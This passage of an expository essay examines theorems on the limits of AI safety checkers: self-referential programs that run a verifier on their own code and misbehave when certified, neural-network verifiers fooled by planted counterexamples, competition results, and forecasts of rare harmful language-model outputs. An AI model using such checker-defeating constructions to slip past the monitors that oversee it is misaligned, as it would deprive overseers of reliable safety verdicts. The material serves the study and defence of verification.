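| Source of the contradiction | A confirmable set would equal one that is not confirmable | q would open the safe because of its own certificate |
| What the argument proves directly | Not every safe program is covered | q is safe and not covered |
| Step from "not all" to "some not" | Needed | Not needed |
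| Result | No program | The code of q |

The code of q is only a constant amount longer than the verifier. Pérez-Acle wrote out q for four simple rulebooks, one of which covers exactly the programs whose text contains no instruction to open the safe. The checking code was between 64 and 409 characters long, and the rest of q added fewer than 950. None of the rulebooks certified its q, and none of these programs opened the safe within 100,000 steps, though only the proof shows that they never will.

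That proof depends on the rulebook being sound. If the verifier has a bug and accepts some certificate for q, q will find it and open the safe, so we can trust q exactly as far as we can trust the verifier's results for q.

Anyone who has proved the rulebook sound can add q to it. The enlarged rulebook is also sound, so the same construction yields another safe program that it omits. Repeating this gives an endless list of safe programs that the original rulebook omits. If the certificates are proofs in Peano arithmetic, "q is safe" is a version of the sentence Gödel used in 1931 to show that arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove.

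Pérez-Acle's construction can also produce a program that breaks a rule. The response rule requires a program to eventually answer every request. Suppose a second rulebook is meant to cover the programs that violate this rule, and covers no others. Let q be a program that searches for a valid certificate that q violates the rule, and answers every request once it finds one. If a certificate existed, q would comply, but the rulebook covers only violators, so there is no certificate. So q never answers any request, which violates the rule, and the rulebook does not cover it. This cannot happen with the safety rule, because its violations are confirmable, so a rulebook can cover them all.

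One of the variants in the preprint needs a repair. To find a program q that complies with the response rule but is missing from a sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle lets q search for a certificate of its own compliance, stop answering if it finds one, and answer otherwise. But an unsuccessful search never ends, so this q would never answer. The repair is to have q test only the first n certificates when it receives request n. If a valid certificate existed, q would leave all later requests unanswered, which contradicts soundness. So no valid certificate exists, and q answers every request.

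### Programs written at random

Programs like q are written to make a particular checker fail. To see how often a checker fails on ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 for each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. His test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if the safe was still closed. He left out programs when he could not establish whether they would ever open the safe.

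About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost immediately. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but wrongly permitted 30.2% of those with 24 instructions. A 32-step test missed 0.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs. Across the entire sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 or more steps missed none.

The same test worked less well for the confidentiality rule, which requires a program to publish the same sequence whichever secret it receives. The test wrongly forbade 5,433 compliant programs after 1,024 steps and 5,434 after 4,096. Each one publishes the same endless sequence with both secrets, but at different speeds, so the two runs look different no matter when the test stops.

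Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones. For safety, his numbers support this conclusion about random strings of instructions. They are weaker evidence about programs written by an AI system, which does not choose its instructions at random, and no evidence about a system that chooses them to get past the checker.

He also tested a program that is hard for a different reason. It searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one. After a million steps the test still permits it, but nobody knows whether the test is right, because the conjecture is open. The program is specific, but so far it is not an example of a safe program that a rulebook omits or an unsafe one that a test permits.

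### Infinitely many safe actions that no program can list

Emil Post's simple sets, from 1944, show that more work cannot always turn the kind of proof used for Corollary 3.3 into the kind used for Proposition 3.10. A simple set is confirmable, and infinitely many numbers lie outside it, but no algorithm can keep producing new numbers outside it.

To construct one, suppose the controller's actions are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Number all the programs that print numbers in the same way, and run them side by side. The first time program e prints a number larger than 2e, declare the action with that number catastrophic. Each program makes at most one action catastrophic, and all other actions are safe.

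- Of the actions from 0 to 2n, at most n are catastrophic. If program e condemns one of them, its number is larger than 2e and at most 2n, so e is less than n. This leaves at least n + 1 safe actions, and since n can be as large as we like, there are infinitely many.
- No program prints infinitely many different actions, all of them safe. If program e prints infinitely many different numbers, one of them is larger than 2e, and the first such number belongs to a catastrophic action.

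So the safe actions are not confirmable, because an algorithm that confirmed them could also print them all. The argument of Corollary 3.3 then applies word for word. A sound rulebook for this plant covers a confirmable set of safe actions. That set cannot contain every safe action, so the rulebook omits one.

But no method can compute, for every sound rulebook, a safe action that the rulebook omits. With such a method, we could start with an empty rulebook, compute a safe action, add it to the rulebook, and repeat. This would list infinitely many safe actions, which is impossible.

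Sometimes we can still narrow the choice to a finite list. Suppose we know that a sound rulebook covers exactly k actions. At least k + 1 of the actions from 0 to 2k are safe, so at least one of them is safe and missing from the rulebook. This gives us 2k + 1 candidates, as in Herbrand's theorem, but we may not know which one is right.

The safety rule for programs is different because a program can run the verifier and make its own behaviour depend on the result. An action in Post's construction is only a number, and the construction fixes which numbers are catastrophic without reference to any rulebook.

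### Is the silent program permitted?

Many impossibility results about AI cite Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem about properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The usual proof uses the silent program, which runs forever without doing anything visible. Suppose the silent program lacks the property and some program a has it. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I without showing anything and then behaves like a. If T halts on I, the new program has the property. If not, it behaves like the silent program and lacks the property. So a program that decided the property would also decide whether T halts on I. If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a program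 b that lacks it.

The proof of Rice's theorem therefore has two cases, depending on whether the silent program has the property. It is still constructive, because we can choose the case without excluded middle, even for properties where the question might be very hard. We are trying to refute the assumption that a decider exists, and a decider is always right, so we can apply it to the silent program and use its output to tell which case applies.

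*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. Its proof uses the construction above but omits the second case and assumes that the new program lacks the property if T runs forever. This is false for "never opens the safe", since a program that does nothing has that property. Adding the second case repairs the proof.

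As with the harming problem, we can also ask for a program that the checker misjudges. Given a checker that always answers, we can write a program that runs the checker on its own code, behaves like b if the checker classifies it as having the property, and behaves like a otherwise. The checker is wrong about this program. The construction doesn't use the silent program, but it does need a, which has the property, and b, which lacks it. If we know only that the property cannot hold of every program and cannot fail for every program, we can still refute the existence of a decider, but we can't write the misjudged program.

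Melo and colleagues also informally describe a program of this sort. It imitates an existing model on most inputs, but it also runs the checker on its own code. If the result is "aligned", the program gives a bad output on at least one input, and if the result is "misaligned", it gives good outputs there. A "misaligned" result is wrong only if the existing model is aligned, because otherwise the program may copy the model's faults and be misaligned.

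The silent program matters again for checkers that may run forever. Pérez-Acle shows that any rule about visible behaviour either permits or forbids the silent program, and that whichever group contains it, the permitted programs or the forbidden ones, cannot be confirmed. The safety and confidentiality rules permit silence, and the response rule forbids it. We have no decider here whose output could settle which group contains the silent program, so we have to know what the rule implies about silence. If that depended on an open problem, we would know constructively that the two groups are not both confirmable, but not which one is unconfirmable.

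### Checkers that only look at outputs

More recent theorems, in three single-author preprints from 2025 and 2026, use other branches of mathematics: learning theory, finite-model theory, and measure and dimension.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) considers checkers that test a system by its outputs on finitely many inputs. In the main example, the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and each system has a setting θ in the same range. The system outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 for at least 95% of the range.

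The systems with settings 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers. A checker that tests no input in that range receives the same outputs from both systems and must give both the same verdict, although only the first is aligned. It therefore either certifies the misaligned system or rejects the aligned one, so in this case Agarwal constructs a system that the checker misjudges.

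The example is less worrying than it looks, because a checker can tell the two systems apart by trying the single input 0.05. A checker that certifies exactly the systems that output 1 there never certifies a misaligned system and rejects only one aligned system, the one with θ = 0.05. Agarwal proves that a sound checker with n queries must reject a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, but this result allows the boundary between aligned and misaligned to be set after the checker has chosen its inputs. The standard a checker applies is usually known in advance.

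We can still find a misjudged system for every checker that only examines outputs, even one that is given the boundary. We run the checker on the system with setting 0.05 and record the inputs it tests. We then choose a second setting slightly above 0.05 but below every larger input on the list. The checker cannot distinguish the two systems, and only the first is aligned.

For other kinds of systems, Agarwal assumes, without constructing a pair, that for any finite set of inputs there are two systems with the same outputs on those inputs but different alignment scores. This assumption is not quite enough, because both scores can be high enough to count as aligned. The theorem also does not apply to a checker that reads the system's parameters. In the example, such a checker would compare θ with 0.05.

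*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) contains a similar theorem about systems that change over time. At each stage, the checker examines the system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs that we can compute in advance, and it accepts the system if it finds no fault there. We can write a system that behaves correctly on exactly those inputs and misbehaves on all others. This system passes every check but violates the rule at every stage.

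This is also an explicit construction, but the theorem assumes that at every stage we can find an input the checker has not tried, with an output that breaks the rule. This assumption does not always hold. If the rule concerns only the answer to input 0, and the checker always tries input 0, then the checker is right about every system.

Agarwal's second theorem concerns computing time. Deciding whether an ordinary neural network satisfies even a simple requirement is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions we can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP). If they are right, no fast checker gives the correct verdict on every network.

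The theorem does not identify a network that a given fast checker misjudges, but we can search for one. Slow programs exist that always give the right verdict on simple requirements, at least over a limited range of inputs. We can list the networks whose parameters are fractions and run the fast checker and a slow program on each until they disagree. If P ≠ NP, they cannot agree forever, so Markov's principle lets us conclude that the search will end. That conclusion depends on a conjecture, because nobody has proved P ≠ NP.

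### All possible hardware

Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to argue that the finiteness of real computers does not let us establish safety by checking every state. Trakhtenbrot showed that for any Turing machine M, there is a logical sentence that is true in some finite structure if and only if M halts. It follows that no algorithm can list all the sentences true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita interprets the finite structures as hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify every safety property that holds on all of them.

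The proof constructs neither an unsafe configuration nor a property that a given checker fails to certify. The method of Proposition 3.10 does produce an uncertified property, though not an unsafe configuration. Let M search for a certificate that the sentence "M does not halt" is true in every finite structure, and let M halt if it finds one. If the certificates are sound, M never halts, so the sentence is true but has no certificate.

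An unsafe configuration is easier to find. We can list all finite structures and check a given sentence in each. So if someone proves that not every configuration has a certain safety property, Markov's principle guarantees that the search will reach one without it.

Gumbau Mezquita also studies systems that rewrite themselves, where a fixed procedure updates every program to its next version. Under certain assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. One assumption is that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe, so the proof does not have to construct such a case. Another is that a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, which excludes rules like "never open the safe".

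He infers from this theorem that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be safe. His own example refutes this. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update deletes all its answers except the one to input 0. No updated program answers every input, so if we know that a program is safe now, we also know that its next version will be unsafe. The original question is undecidable in this example because we may not know whether the current version is safe.

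### Safe systems with measure zero

Each setting of an AI system's parameters gives a policy, which assigns an output to every input. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that the safe policies have measure zero among all the policies the system could have. If we chose the parameters at random from a continuous range, the resulting policy would then be unsafe with probability 1.

This statement does not identify an unsafe policy or even imply that a computer could store one. The parameters of any network on a computer are fractions, and the set of all fractions between 0 and 1 has measure zero. So Yao's claim about measure could be true even if every network anyone can store is safe and all the unsafe ones have parameters with infinitely many digits. The plant with the computable pressure curve was similar, since all the openings a program can calculate fit into half of the range.

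Yao does assume something that yields an unsafe policy directly, namely that for any finite set of inputs and any pattern of yes-or-no answers to them, some setting of the system's parameters produces that pattern. If answering "yes" to some request is harmful, we can choose a policy that answers "yes". But then the existence of an unsafe policy is trivial and doesn't tell us whether training will produce it.

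Yao's preprint also has a theorem about computing time, that verifying safety is coNP-complete, about as hard as the problem Agarwal considers for neural networks. Both theorems concern a checker that has to handle every system of a certain kind. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites them to support the claim that alignment is not solvable, but adds that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. He also mentions that Ball and colleagues did construct systems, namely language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

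### Particular systems and proven parts

The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers connected with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes this point against journalists who took the theorem to mean that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

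The objection is about the order of "every" and "some". Every checker that always answers gets some program wrong, but there is no single program that they all get wrong. One trivial checker always answers "harmful" and another always answers "harmless", and classically one of them is right about any given program, though we may not know which. Proving that not every system can be certified therefore doesn't show that any particular deployed system is uncertifiable, let alone unsafe.

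Particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be solved, as with the busy beaver. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues used it to illustrate how hard containment is. They reported that about 40 five-state machines probably ran forever, but that nobody had proved it. The 2024 proof of the five-state limit settled whether each of them halts.

Alfonseca and colleagues must assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program in order to apply their theorem to it. CSER also replies that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems we want it to solve do not require it to run them. This reply was more convincing in 2021 than it is now, because AI agents now routinely write programs and submit them for execution. That is why Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper for such programs.

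But Pérez-Acle points out that the gatekeeper does not have to classify every program correctly. It only needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. For example, if it only has to admit programs that load a number and return it, it can recognise these from their code and refuse everything else. The Linux kernel uses this approach for small extension programs. Its verifier admits only those it can prove safe, and so rejects some safe ones too.

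Melo and colleagues propose to build alignment in from the start. Their method starts with a finite set of components and operations proved aligned, and combines them only in ways proved to preserve alignment. Every system built this way is aligned, and there are infinitely many of them. The proof is constructive because it turns the plan for building any such system into a proof that the system is aligned.

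Any model that always halts can be made to return only approved outputs. A judge, which is a program that also always halts, checks each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default instead. This requires every input to have an approved output. A constructive proof of that contains a method for finding one. Without a constructive proof, the system can try all possible outputs until the judge approves one.

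The filtered system satisfies the judge whatever the model inside it outputs, so nobody has to analyse the model. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the method doesn't require deciding whether an arbitrary model is aligned. But the guarantee depends on the model halting. An agent that calls the model repeatedly may run forever and never produce a final output for the judge to check. Melo and colleagues therefore want a counter or similar mechanism that forces the agent to stop.

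Gumbau Mezquita objects that this only moves the difficulty. We can check one finite machine exhaustively, at least in principle, but by Trakhtenbrot's theorem we cannot do the same for all finite machines, and a system that rewrites itself may turn into any of them. The objection has some force for a system that can rewrite itself without limit, but none for a filter that the system cannot modify, since the filter's guarantee does not depend on which model produces the outputs.

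The judge is a bigger problem for the filter. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining a function that approves exactly the outputs we want. If the judge approves an output that bursts the main valve, the proof about the filter is still correct, and so is the proof that every system built this way satisfies the judge.

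## What supports a claim that an unsafe action exists

Engineers who report that a plant is unsafe may have any of four results, which support different conclusions:

- They have tested venting and found that it is catastrophic. They can conclude that some action is catastrophic, and they can program the controller to block it.
- They have proved that not every action is safe. They can refuse to certify the list as a whole, but they may not know which action to block.
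- They have tried to prove that every action is safe, and failed. They can refuse a certificate if the rules require a proof, but they can't conclude that any action is catastrophic, or even that not every action is safe.
- They have estimated that harm has a positive probability. They can use the estimate to decide how much testing or protection is worth paying for, but it depends on their assumptions and doesn't identify an action.

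The headline "Plant unsafe" would fit all four.

### Finite lists and the cost of searching

Engineers who have proved that not every action is safe can find an unsafe action by testing them one by one, provided the list of actions is finite and the harm test always ends. This search does not require Markov's principle.

The remaining problem is how long the tests take. A controller with 20 on-off switches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, and at a thousand tests per second the engineers finish in under 18 minutes. With 100 switches there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion tests per second. Constructive logic treats the two controllers alike, because the proof interpretation requires only a method that ends, however long it takes.

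Sometimes we can prove that a harmful case exists without testing anything. Suppose every command to the controller is 257 bits long. The safety system computes a 256-bit fingerprint of each command and uses it to look up whether somebody has approved the command. If two commands have the same fingerprint, approving one also lets the other through. There are 2²⁵⁷ commands and only half as many fingerprints, so by the pigeonhole principle two commands must share one. The proof is constructive, because computing the fingerprints one by one must produce a repeat within the first 2²⁵⁶ + 1 commands.

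How hard it is to find such a pair depends on the fingerprint function. If the function drops the last bit, any two commands that differ only in that bit have the same fingerprint. If it assigns fingerprints as though at random, the engineers can expect a repeat after trying about 2¹²⁸ commands, which would take more than 10 trillion years at a billion billion commands per second. Cryptographers design functions such as SHA-256 so that nobody can find a pair much faster.

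Many such pairs exist, but they are hard to find. Fewer than 2²⁵⁶ commands can have a fingerprint to themselves, because 2²⁵⁶ of them would use up all the fingerprints and leave none for the rest. So more than half of all commands share a fingerprint with another command. An engineer who picks a command at random will probably pick one of these, but can't show which other command it collides with.

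There is a very short program that prints a colliding pair immediately, because the pair can be written into its code. But nobody can write this program without knowing the pair.

### Programs with a time limit

Time limits have a similar effect on the gatekeeper that Pérez-Acle studies. If the safety rule covers only a program's first T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and check whether it opens the safe. The confidentiality rule also becomes decidable under a time limit, as does the response rule if it covers a fixed number of requests.

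His Theorem 3 shows that this is close to the best possible. For any checker and any limit T, he again uses a program that runs the checker on its own code, this time with limit T. The program opens the safe if the checker answers "permitted" and does nothing if it answers "forbidden".

If the checker answers well before step T, it is wrong whichever answer it gives. A checker that is always right must therefore take so long that the program reaches the limit before the checker answers. On machines that can simulate other programs with only a constant slowdown, the checker's running time must be at least proportional to T. The program stays short because it needs only a fixed part and the number T, which adds about 40 bits for a limit of a trillion steps.

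The correct answer for this program is "permitted", because it does nothing visible in its first T steps. But if someone lets it run past the limit, it will eventually receive this answer and open the safe. So the certificate protects the plant only if something stops the program at step T.

The theorem also applies to computers with finite memory. A program with m bits of memory, including its current position in the code, has at most 2ᵐ states. If it hasn't opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. So its safety is decidable, but a checker that is always correct needs a number of steps proportional to 2ᵐ for some programs of this size. With 100 bits, this is comparable to testing the controller with 100 switches. Pérez-Acle also proves that such a checker needs almost as much memory as the programs it checks.

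These are worst cases, and short tests did well on his random programs. But a checker that is faster than running every program to the limit must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. If it gives no answer, the engineers have learned nothing about whether the program is harmful.

### Neural networks: proof, counterexample or "unknown"

Verifiers for neural networks often return no answer. They typically check whether a network that classifies a photograph correctly will still do so after small changes to the pixels. Let h(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Engineers want a proof that h(x) > 0 for every image x within a certain distance of the original. A counterexample is an image within that distance for which h(x) ≤ 0.

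There are infinitely many such images if pixels can have any real value. But many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are on or off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can find its lowest value. A network with k neurons has at most 2ᵏ on/off combinations. A complete verifier covers all of them, if necessary, and returns a proof or a counterexample. So for these networks, as for finite lists, we can get from "not every input is safe" to an unsafe input.

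An incomplete verifier is faster, but may return "unknown". Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons:

h(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1. A verifier that keeps only these two ranges can conclude that the outputs add up to at most 2, so h(x) is at least −0.5. This doesn't prove that h(x) is positive. The worst case in this calculation, where both neurons output 1, is called an abstract counterexample. No real input produces it, because the first neuron outputs 1 only if x = 1 and the second only if x = −1. The two outputs always add up to the absolute value of x, and h(x) is never below 0.5.

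The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and the sum is again at most 1. Both cases give h(x) ≥ 0.5, which completes the proof. Repeating such splits is called branch and bound. Agarwal cites α,β-CROWN as a fast verifier that gives up completeness, but that describes only its range calculations. The full tool also uses branch and bound, which can settle more cases but can take much longer.

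With a time limit, even a complete verifier may fail to settle a property. How much this matters in practice depends on the network, as the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) show. One benchmark uses networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive neurons. Yet three tools settled all 186 properties within the limit of 116 seconds per property, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

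Image classifiers were harder to verify. To prepare another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds for each, and it ran out of time on 2,994. For one network, it proved that the classification was correct and robust for 60.28% of 10,000 images. Reporting the other 39.72% as unsafe would include 1,433 images for which the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

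### Planted counterexamples

Verifiers can also contain bugs, and a false proof is hard to notice if nobody has a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the developers of the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in one benchmark. No other tool could refute any of the proofs, but they later turned out to be unsound.

To catch such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (*SoundnessBench*, 2024) trained 26 small networks to have counterexamples that only the researchers knew. Each network took an input of 10 to 75 numbers. For each one, they chose 20 random inputs with random labels, and for ten of these they also chose a nearby point that the network would be trained to misclassify.

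The training had two conflicting goals. The network had to give the wrong answer at the planted points, but only by a small margin, so that nothing in the surrounding area would reveal them. It also had to give the right answer everywhere else near the 20 inputs. The researchers repeatedly searched for other errors and trained the network to correct them. Correcting new errors tended to bring back old ones, so they kept training on the errors from the last 300 rounds.

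They then tried to find the planted points with much stronger attacks. One attack started from 1,000 random points and moved each one 5,000 times in the direction that seemed most likely to cause an error. Of the 260 planted points, 206 worked as counterexamples that none of the attacks found.

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds for each of the 206 cases. Three of the four "proved" some networks robust that were not:

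| Type of network | Hidden counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, first network | 1 | α,β-CROWN: 1; NeuralSAT: 1 |
| Average pooling, second network | 9 | α,β-CROWN: 6 or 9; NeuralSAT: 3 or 9 |
| Tanh neurons | 10 | Marabou (2023 version): 10 |
| Transformer, first network | 10 | Marabou (2023 version): 9 |
| Transformer, second network | 10 | Marabou (2023 version): 10 |

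Where the table has two numbers, the result depended on how the verifier split the problem. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used the same library for their range calculations. Its calculations were correct only when the windows in an average-pooling layer didn't overlap or leave gaps, and it gave no warning when the ranges were wrong. Its developers used the planted examples to fix the error. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, but its 2024 version gave no false proofs on the networks it could handle. The fourth verifier, PyRAT, also gave no false proofs.

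The planted points refuted these proofs without anyone having to find the faulty line of code first. Millions of attack steps on a case missed a counterexample that was there, so failing to find one doesn't show that a network is safe. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that it is unsafe either.

### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

The organisers of the 2026 competition gave a tool 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. They deducted 150 points for each wrong result. If two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply an input, and the organisers ran the network on it. A tool that reported "safe" did not have to supply its proof, though Ladner and colleagues want to require proofs in the long term.

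Thirteen tools took part in the main track, and eight of them received penalties:

| Tool | Problems solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| N2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| Act | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
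| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The penalties cover reported violations without a valid counterexample as well as wrong verdicts, so we can't use them to count wrong verdicts. Agate, an early version of a new tool, supplied no counterexample that the organisers accepted, so some of its 955 penalties may be for networks that really did violate the property. The scoring penalised a true claim that an unsafe input exists as heavily as a false one if the tool could not produce the input.

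The competition also included a benchmark with planted counterexamples, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that every case in that year's edition had a counterexample, so a "safe" verdict probably pointed to a bug. In 2026, the 60 cases were a mix of safe and unsafe. Five tools each reported safety proofs for 14 of them and received no penalty for these. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 others and received its only main-track penalty on the remaining case. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples, NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties, and PyRAT found 7. The best tools can now find planted counterexamples, but many tools still miss most of them.

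Even checking a counterexample can be complicated, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers but computers round. Earlier competitions therefore accepted inputs that broke the specification by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received points for a "counterexample" slightly outside the permitted range. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. A tool still got its points if the network's output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers did not count that input as a refutation of another tool's proof.

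This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the organisers' run of the network also involves rounding. An input very close to the boundary may be a counterexample on one computer and not on another. To find out whether their controller is unsafe, engineers should therefore test the input on the hardware and software that the controller uses.

### Forecasts of failures that nobody has observed

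Suppose the engineers test 1,000 randomly chosen actions and all of them are safe. They can then be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the actions are catastrophic, because at a higher rate they would probably have found one. In a million random uses, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 catastrophes. But 0.3% is an upper limit, and the test results are also compatible with a rate of zero.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from tests that find no failures. A language model normally picks its words at random, so the same query may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. The researchers call the probability that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They measure it for a small set of queries and predict the highest value in a much larger set.

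In their main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only for helpfulness wrote queries asking how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries from each prompt and tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. In most experiments, they chose a harmful text and used the model's word probabilities to calculate how likely it was to produce that text, or a keyword in it, rather than waiting for a harmful answer. From 100, 500 or 1,000 of the queries, they then forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

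The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It assumes that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, which often describes the extremes of large samples. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is then roughly linear in that score when the score is high. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

In terms of probabilities, this means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. For example:

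| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The number of zeros halves in each row, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. None of the first 1,000 queries is likely to get a harmful answer on a single try, but one query in 100,000 is forecast to get one every tenth try.

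The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 refer to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

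A forecast like the one in the table neither contains a query that gets a harmful answer one time in ten nor proves that one exists. Suppose engineers record the highest pressure in a vessel on each of 1,000 days, then extend the curve to forecast that the pressure will exceed 10 bar about once in 100,000 days. But the vessel has a relief valve that opens at 9 bar, and the pressure has never been that high. The measurements don't reflect the valve's effect, so the forecast can be wrong even if every measurement is accurate. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their small samples may miss the extreme cases. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, so the forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

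For language models, the claim that harm has a positive probability is almost empty. A standard model gives every possible next word a positive probability, so unrestricted sampling can produce any harmful text of permitted length, however well the model is trained. Dangerous models differ from harmless ones only in how likely they are to produce such text.

A proof that at least a certain positive share of actions is catastrophic would be much stronger than an estimate. If every action were safe, this share would be zero, so the proof implies that not every action is safe. It also lets the engineers find a catastrophic action by drawing actions at random and testing them. If at least 1 in 10,000 actions is catastrophic, 46,050 draws will find one with a probability of at least 99%.

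An observed failure is a witness if somebody has recorded it. For a language model, the record should include the answer as well as the query, because the same query may get a harmless answer next time. If the record is lost, the engineers know that something went wrong but not which action caused it, as in the burst valve example.

Sometimes no individual query is worth blocking. If 90,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 59%. The developer has good reason to expect harm, but blocking any one query would barely reduce that chance.

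### The program that waits for Goldbach

Brouwer often argued against a general principle by showing that it would settle an open problem. Logicians call such an argument a weak counterexample. Pérez-Acle's tests include a program that opens the safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. This program provides a weak counterexample because it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

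Suppose someone claims to have a method that decides for any program whether it is safe. Using the method on this program would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has done. So we have no reason to believe the claim, but we haven't refuted it, because the person might have such a method and not have used it yet. To refute it, we need Turing's theorem, which doesn't depend on any open problem.

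The weak counterexample shows that nobody can currently assert constructively that the program is either safe or unsafe, but it is not evidence that the program is unsafe. To show that, someone would have to find an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and Pérez-Acle reports that none exists below 4 × 10¹⁸. If the program checks a billion even numbers per second, it will therefore keep the safe closed for at least 63 years. An engineer who has to guarantee the plant's safety for only 50 years can approve the program today.

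No one can prove that the program is neither safe nor unsafe, because intuitionistic logic refutes "neither A nor not A" for every statement A. The usual axioms of arithmetic may be unable to prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture, but a proof of this would show that the program is safe. If the program ever opened the safe, it would have found an even number that refutes the conjecture by a finite calculation, and the axioms are sufficient for every such calculation.

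Any open problem that replaces Goldbach's conjecture must have the right form. Pérez-Acle suggests the Collatz conjecture. Start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. But a program can't search for a number that fails and then open the safe, because if the sequence from some number grows forever, the program will keep calculating without ever detecting the failure. The conjecture works better with the response rule. A program that answers request n once the sequence starting from n + 1 reaches 1 will answer every request if and only if the Collatz conjecture is true.
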